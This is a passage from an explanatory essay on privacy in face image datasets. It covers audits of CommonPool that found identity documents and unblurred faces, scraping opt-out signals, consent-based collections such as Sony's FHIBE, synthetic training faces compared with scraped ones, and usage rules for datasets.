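In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Rachel Hong and colleagues tested CommonPool's safeguards. In April 2025 they downloaded its smallest official version, a random sample of 12.8 million entries, or 0.1% of the whole. About a fifth of the links no longer worked. They used software to flag captions and text inside pictures that looked like names, addresses or identity numbers, then examined flagged pictures themselves because the software often mistook random digits for bank details.

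They found credit cards, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates. They also found 805 legible job applications that did not look fake, and matched 168 of them to a real person's online profile or a news report. Scaled up, that means at least 136,000 such applications in the full collection. Some disclosed a disability or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

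To test the blurring, the researchers also ran Amazon's commercial face detector on 100,000 random pictures. It found faces in 1,445 pictures where SCRFD had found none. They checked all 1,445 and confirmed 854 human faces. The rest were drawings or false alarms.

- 854 out of 100,000 is 0.854% of all pictures.
- 0.854% of 12.8 billion is about 109 million pictures with an unblurred face.

The published range is 100 to 119 million. The true number is probably higher, since Amazon's detector misses faces too. Most of the missed faces covered less than 400 square pixels, the area of a 20-by-20 square, and would be hard to recognise. But some were clear. Of the 854 pictures, 52 came with a name and 48 unmistakably showed a child under 13.

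SCRFD performs reasonably well. Compared with Amazon's software, which found faces in about 19,000 of the 100,000 pictures, it missed a face in roughly 4.5% of them. At the same proportion, about 2.4 billion pictures in the full collection have faces. A detector that missed only 1% of these would leave 24 million unblurred, and one that missed 0.1% would leave 2.4 million. Finding them by hand is impractical, because looking through the collection at one second per picture would take one person working 2,000 hours a year about 1,800 years.

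Blurring is worth doing because it would probably hide Ana's face if the user left it on, but a developer cannot truthfully promise that its collection contains no faces. Blurring also leaves the caption and sometimes information stored in the image file. Of 5,000 pictures with location tags that Hong's team examined, 28.6% gave exact coordinates, and about 6% of those also contained a full name. Developers have little excuse for keeping these tags, since deleting them is easy and needs no face detector.

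### Signals that refuse scraping

Website operators can refuse scraping in robots.txt or in their terms of service, and photographers can add a copyright notice or a watermark. Collectors often don't obey all of these, perhaps because they would lose many pictures if they did.

In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Chung Peng Lee and colleagues looked for all four signals in CommonPool. They used 4.8 million and 47.7 million downloadable pictures with English captions from two of its smaller versions. Two people read the terms of service of the 50 most common web domains, which supplied about 45% of the pictures.

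| Signal | Who normally sets it | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Website or image host | About 60% of pictures from the 50 most common domains came from domains that prohibit scraping |
| robots.txt | Website or image host | Where the file named OpenAI's crawler, it blocked that crawler completely for 93% of the pictures. Where it addressed all crawlers, it did so for only 3.9% |
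| Copyright notice | Photographer or picture agency | About 2.6% of pictures, mostly in data hidden in the image file |
| Watermark | Photographer or picture agency | 106 of 955 pictures checked by hand, or 9 to 13% allowing for chance |

CommonPool's links come from web archives made between 2014 and 2022, before many site operators objected to AI training. In the smaller sample, about 353,000 pictures came from sites whose robots.txt mentions the crawler that built those archives, and 89% of these pictures were on sites that now block it entirely. The operators presumably began blocking the crawler after it had visited, but CommonPool still links to their pictures.

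Robots.txt also relies on crawlers identifying themselves. A site that blocks only OpenAI's crawler does not block someone downloading CommonPool. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, the download tool ignores robots.txt, although by default it respects a refusal attached to an individual image.

Even a careful user would struggle to find the right terms of service, because CommonPool lists the address of each image file but not of the page that displayed it. If the friend's travel blog stores its pictures on Amazon's servers, the list shows an Amazon address, and Amazon's terms don't cover what the blog allows. Among pictures from the 50 most common domains, 27.1% came from networks that deliver images for other sites and 18.6% from web hosting services. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* recommends publishing the page address too, which would also let Ana search for the blog by name.

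Watermarks are visible to people but hard for software to find reliably. The detector that did best on a standard test set classified 97% of the pictures correctly. On pictures from CommonPool, it found only 52% of the watermarked ones, and most of the pictures it flagged had no watermark.

Better tools and a common standard could fix much of this, but they would not give the person in the picture control over the signals. Whoever runs the website sets the robots.txt file, and whoever took or sells the photograph adds the watermark. Ana benefits if her friend's host happens to forbid scraping, but if the host allows it, she is exposed without anyone having asked her. A website could also block outside scrapers and then supply the same pictures to an AI company itself. OkCupid gave its users' photographs directly to Clarifai, so even the strictest robots.txt file would not have helped them.

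Lee and colleagues want collectors to ask for permission first instead of waiting for a refusal. That would help photographers a lot, but it would change little for Ana unless the person giving permission also had to confirm that the people pictured agreed.

### Paying volunteers

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), made by Sony's AI research company, is an ambitious attempt to collect pictures of people with their consent. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes its 10,318 images of 1,981 people in 81 countries and areas. The participants were all adults and could submit new or old photographs of themselves. Everyone shown signed a consent form that covered biometric data. Sony required its suppliers to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median participant received twelve times that rate.

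When a stranger appeared in the background, software painted over the whole person, and staff then checked every image by hand. This is more thorough than blurring a face, because the stranger eating an ice cream behind Ana would disappear from the picture.

Participants in Sony's image dataset can withdraw at any time and keep their pay, according to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025). Sony confirms the person's identity, deletes the pictures, publishes a new version of the dataset and asks every registered user by email to delete the old one. It aims to handle requests within 30 days and will not keep anyone's data for more than 20 years. But Sony warns in the consent form that withdrawal cannot affect software that others have already developed with the data.

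Collecting images with consent was expensive for Sony. It paid suppliers almost $308,500 for 28,703 images and spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal work and a data platform, not counting the time of 25 staff. It rejected 5,855 images because of problems with consent or copyright forms, and 6,868 for poor quality or breaking the project's rules. It then removed 3,848 more because it suspected that the people who sent them were not the people pictured.

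Consent forms are reliable only if someone checks who signed them, since some people had apparently copied strangers' pictures from the web to collect the fee. After the main checks, staff searched by hand for 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found pictures of 14 of them online. If the rate was the same among the rest, more than 50 people in the finished dataset may never have agreed to be included, although some may have posted their own photographs. Higher pay for people who were hard to recruit probably made cheating more tempting.

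FHIBE's terms forbid training with it, except to detect or reduce bias. It is large enough to test models, but its 1,981 people form only about 2 million pairs. A face recognition system set to one false match per million comparisons would be expected to wrongly match about two of those pairs, too few to measure the rate well. Using several photographs of each person adds comparisons but not people.

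Three widely used face recognition models were less accurate for people who use "she" than for those who use "he", and Xiang and colleagues traced the difference to the women's more varied hairstyles. A developer could therefore make the model more robust to changes of hair instead of scraping more women's faces. This counters the argument that fairness always requires collecting more data.

Meta took a similar approach with video. According to Meta's *Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (2023), 5,567 paid participants in seven countries recorded 26,467 videos of about a minute each. An earlier version, described on Facebook AI's *Casual Conversations dataset* page, included only people in the United States. Meta also intends the v2 data mainly for testing, allows training only on certain labels, and gives participants an email address to request removal. The v2 dataset has nearly three times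 as many people as FHIBE, but they mostly face the camera indoors, and Xiang and colleagues point out that Meta gives no details of how it obtained consent.

Neither collection is close to the size of a scraped training set. Sony kept only about a third of the images it bought, so each image it kept cost about $30 before fixed costs. At that price, half a million images, the size of CASIA-WebFace, would cost about $15 million, and the 42 million in WebFace42M about $1.3 billion. FHIBE's detailed labels made it expensive, so a simpler collection should be cheaper. A large technology company could probably afford the smaller set, so cost is a weak excuse for not getting consent at that scale. It is a much better argument for WebFace42M, which would also require two million volunteers.

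An easier approach is to treat an image licence as a substitute for consent. Haffar, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Multi-Task Faces (MTF) Data Set*, chose 640 celebrities and downloaded pictures of them that Bing listed as public domain or under suitable Creative Commons licences. They rely on the GDPR's exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves. But such licences normally come from photographers, so they are not evidence that the celebrities published the pictures. The resulting dataset is also small, with 5,246 images in the hand-checked version, and the best model trained on it recognised 79.87% of faces correctly.

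### Computer-generated faces

Developers can avoid taking or scraping photos of more people if software can generate the training faces. The software has to produce several pictures of each fictional person, with different lighting, angles and expressions.

Researchers usually compare the resulting models on how well they judge whether two real photographs show the same person, a test on which guessing scores 50%. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) uses ordinary news photographs, CFP-FP pairs front views with profiles, and AgeDB-30 pairs pictures taken about 30 years apart. *Beyond Real Faces* collects the results below, for models with similar networks.

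| Training set | Type | Images | LFW | CFP-FP | AgeDB-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glint360K | Scraped | 17 million | 99.82% | 99.14% | 98.45% |
| MS1MV3 | Scraped | 5.2 million | 99.80% | 98.53% | 98.27% |
| VariFace | Generated | 6 million | 99.60% | 96.37% | 95.68% |
| VIGFace | Generated | 6 million | 99.48% | 97.31% | 93.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace | Scraped | 0.5 million | 99.45% | 95.21% | 94.90% |
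| DigiFace-1M | Generated from consented scans | 1.2 million | 95.82% | 88.77% | 79.72% |

Most recent systems score close to 100% on LFW, according to *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026), so the first column of scores is nearly useless for choosing between the best models. On AgeDB-30, the model trained on VariFace gets about 4.3% of pairs wrong, and the one trained on Glint360K about 1.6%. VariFace needed 6 million images to beat CASIA-WebFace's half million. When the two sets were about the same size, CASIA-WebFace was slightly ahead on average.

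*A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (Vidal, Biesseck and colleagues, 2025) used eight test datasets to compare sets of faces generated with different techniques. It concluded that generated faces capture realistic variation but still perform worse than real data.

Generated faces are therefore good enough for many products, but a developer who wants the best accuracy still has a reason to scrape. Generated faces are also less suited than real ones to setting the threshold at which software declares a match. *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (2026) explains that they can rank models in the right order, but their similarity scores differ from those of real faces. A border agency that set its threshold using generated faces could get more false matches than it intended.

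The larger objection is that many generators learned from scraped faces. The generated set Arc2Face comes from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on LAION pictures and then trained further for Arc2Face on an enlarged version of WebFace42M. It therefore depends on pictures of millions of real people whose permission nobody sought. Other generators learned from CASIA-WebFace, WebFace4M or FFHQ. One competition for synthetic training data prohibited generators trained on CASIA-WebFace but allowed those trained on FFHQ, which has no identity labels, so its rule did not protect the people pictured in FFHQ.

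Defenders of generated faces can argue that one round of scraping is better than many. If laboratories shared generated faces instead of MegaFace 2, Ana's picture would not be on thousands of hard drives. This would be a real benefit, because withdrawals have worked badly, but only if the generated faces are not copies of real ones. *Beyond Real Faces* compared generated faces with those in CASIA-WebFace. Most were not close matches, but some in two sets, IDNet and IDiff-Face, looked so much like real people that the researchers suspected the generator had copied them.

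DigiFace-1M avoids the problem because Microsoft built it from 3D scans of 511 people who had agreed to take part, using computer graphics to vary the hair, accessories, pose and lighting. By one estimate, this kind of rendering costs $7,200 per 100,000 images. The faces look artificial, and models trained only on them perform poorly, as the table shows. But after Microsoft trained the model a little more on real photographs taken with consent, it performed comparably to models trained only on real data, according to Vidal and colleagues.

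That combination is probably the most promising way to build a usable model without scraping anyone's face, though it still needs testing against the largest scraped sets. Digi2Real, a later set, made DigiFace's faces more realistic by running them through Arc2Face. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from about 83% to 88%, but the improvement depends on the scraped faces that Arc2Face learned from.

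### Rules on use

Consent to collection does not settle how the pictures are used later, so some dataset makers also restrict use. Stating an intended use does not by itself prevent other uses. CommonPool's makers meant it for academic research but released the list under a licence that allows commercial use. People have downloaded the DataComp datasets, which include CommonPool, more than 2 million times, and some who reported technical problems said they worked for a company. LAION-5B's makers advised against using it in deployed products without careful checks, but Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen were all trained on parts of it.

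FHIBE's terms are much stricter. Users must register with their name, organisation and purpose. They may not try to identify anyone, republish the images, or use them to test tools for policing, emotion recognition or guessing people's ethnicity. Sony records who downloaded the data so it can email them when a participant withdraws, whereas nobody knows who holds the copies of MS-Celeb-1M.

A contract binds only people who accept it, though, so it would not bind someone who downloads FHIBE from a file-sharing network after a registered user leaks it. Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge that Sony does not use technical means to track what users do, and that participants learned of risks such as deepfakes before signing. Registration also takes longer than clicking a link, and researchers who want to repeat an experiment may find that the version they need no longer exists.

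The rules work only if someone is responsible for them. Sony AI is FHIBE's named steward and promises to answer participants. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* reports that when a person asked for their medical records to be removed from LAION-5B, one of the dataset's makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. A dataset maker that publishes only links can always give this answer, even though its list leads others to the images.

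Excluding children should attract the least opposition of the proposed limits. FHIBE accepts only adults. A web scraper could skip websites made for children, but the CommonPool audit suggests that this would achieve very little. Hong's team looked up 52 sites certified under a US scheme for protecting children's privacy online. These sites supplied 315 of the team's 12.8 million entries, and only 14 of those showed a child's face. That is about 14,000 in the full collection, while the 48 unblurred young children in the random sample of 100,000 pictures point to about 6 million.

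Both estimates rest on small counts, but the gap is far too large to be chance. Pictures of children are mostly on other kinds of site. The researchers found a child's passport, and a photograph of an unconscious child in a hospital bed captioned with the child's full name and illness. They report that such images often came from news articles and blogs. To exclude children properly, a scraper would have to analyse every face to estimate the person's age, and it would misjudge some teenagers. Removing or blurring all faces would be simpler and would also protect adults.

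### The five proposals compared

| Proposal | What it protects against | Who can check it | Does any law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering and blurring | Recognisable faces and documents in general image collections, except those the software misses | Anyone, if the collection is public. Otherwise only the company or a regulator | There is no general duty. The EDPB's draft guidelines expect filtering from generative AI developers who rely on the search engine argument |
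| Opt-out signals | Scraping that a website or photographer has refused | Websites can spot crawlers that identify themselves. The person pictured usually can't check | robots.txt is legally enforceable in Germany, with exceptions for scientific research, according to *How Do Data Owners Say No?* It protects the person pictured only indirectly |
| Consent from volunteers | Use of people's faces without their knowledge | The participants, and any regulator or ethics board that can inspect the forms | Illinois requires it before a company computes a face template. Texas does too, but exempts much AI training. Under the GDPR it is one of several possible exceptions for special category data |
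| Generated faces | Real photographs spreading with the training set | Outsiders, if they have both the generated faces and the generator's training pictures | No, but a developer relying on legitimate interest under the GDPR must consider less intrusive alternatives |
| Rules on use | Identification, surveillance and republication by registered users | The steward, though it cannot see what users do in private | Mostly a matter of contract. The GDPR restricts reuse for incompatible purposes, and the AI Act bans adding faces to recognition databases through untargeted scraping |
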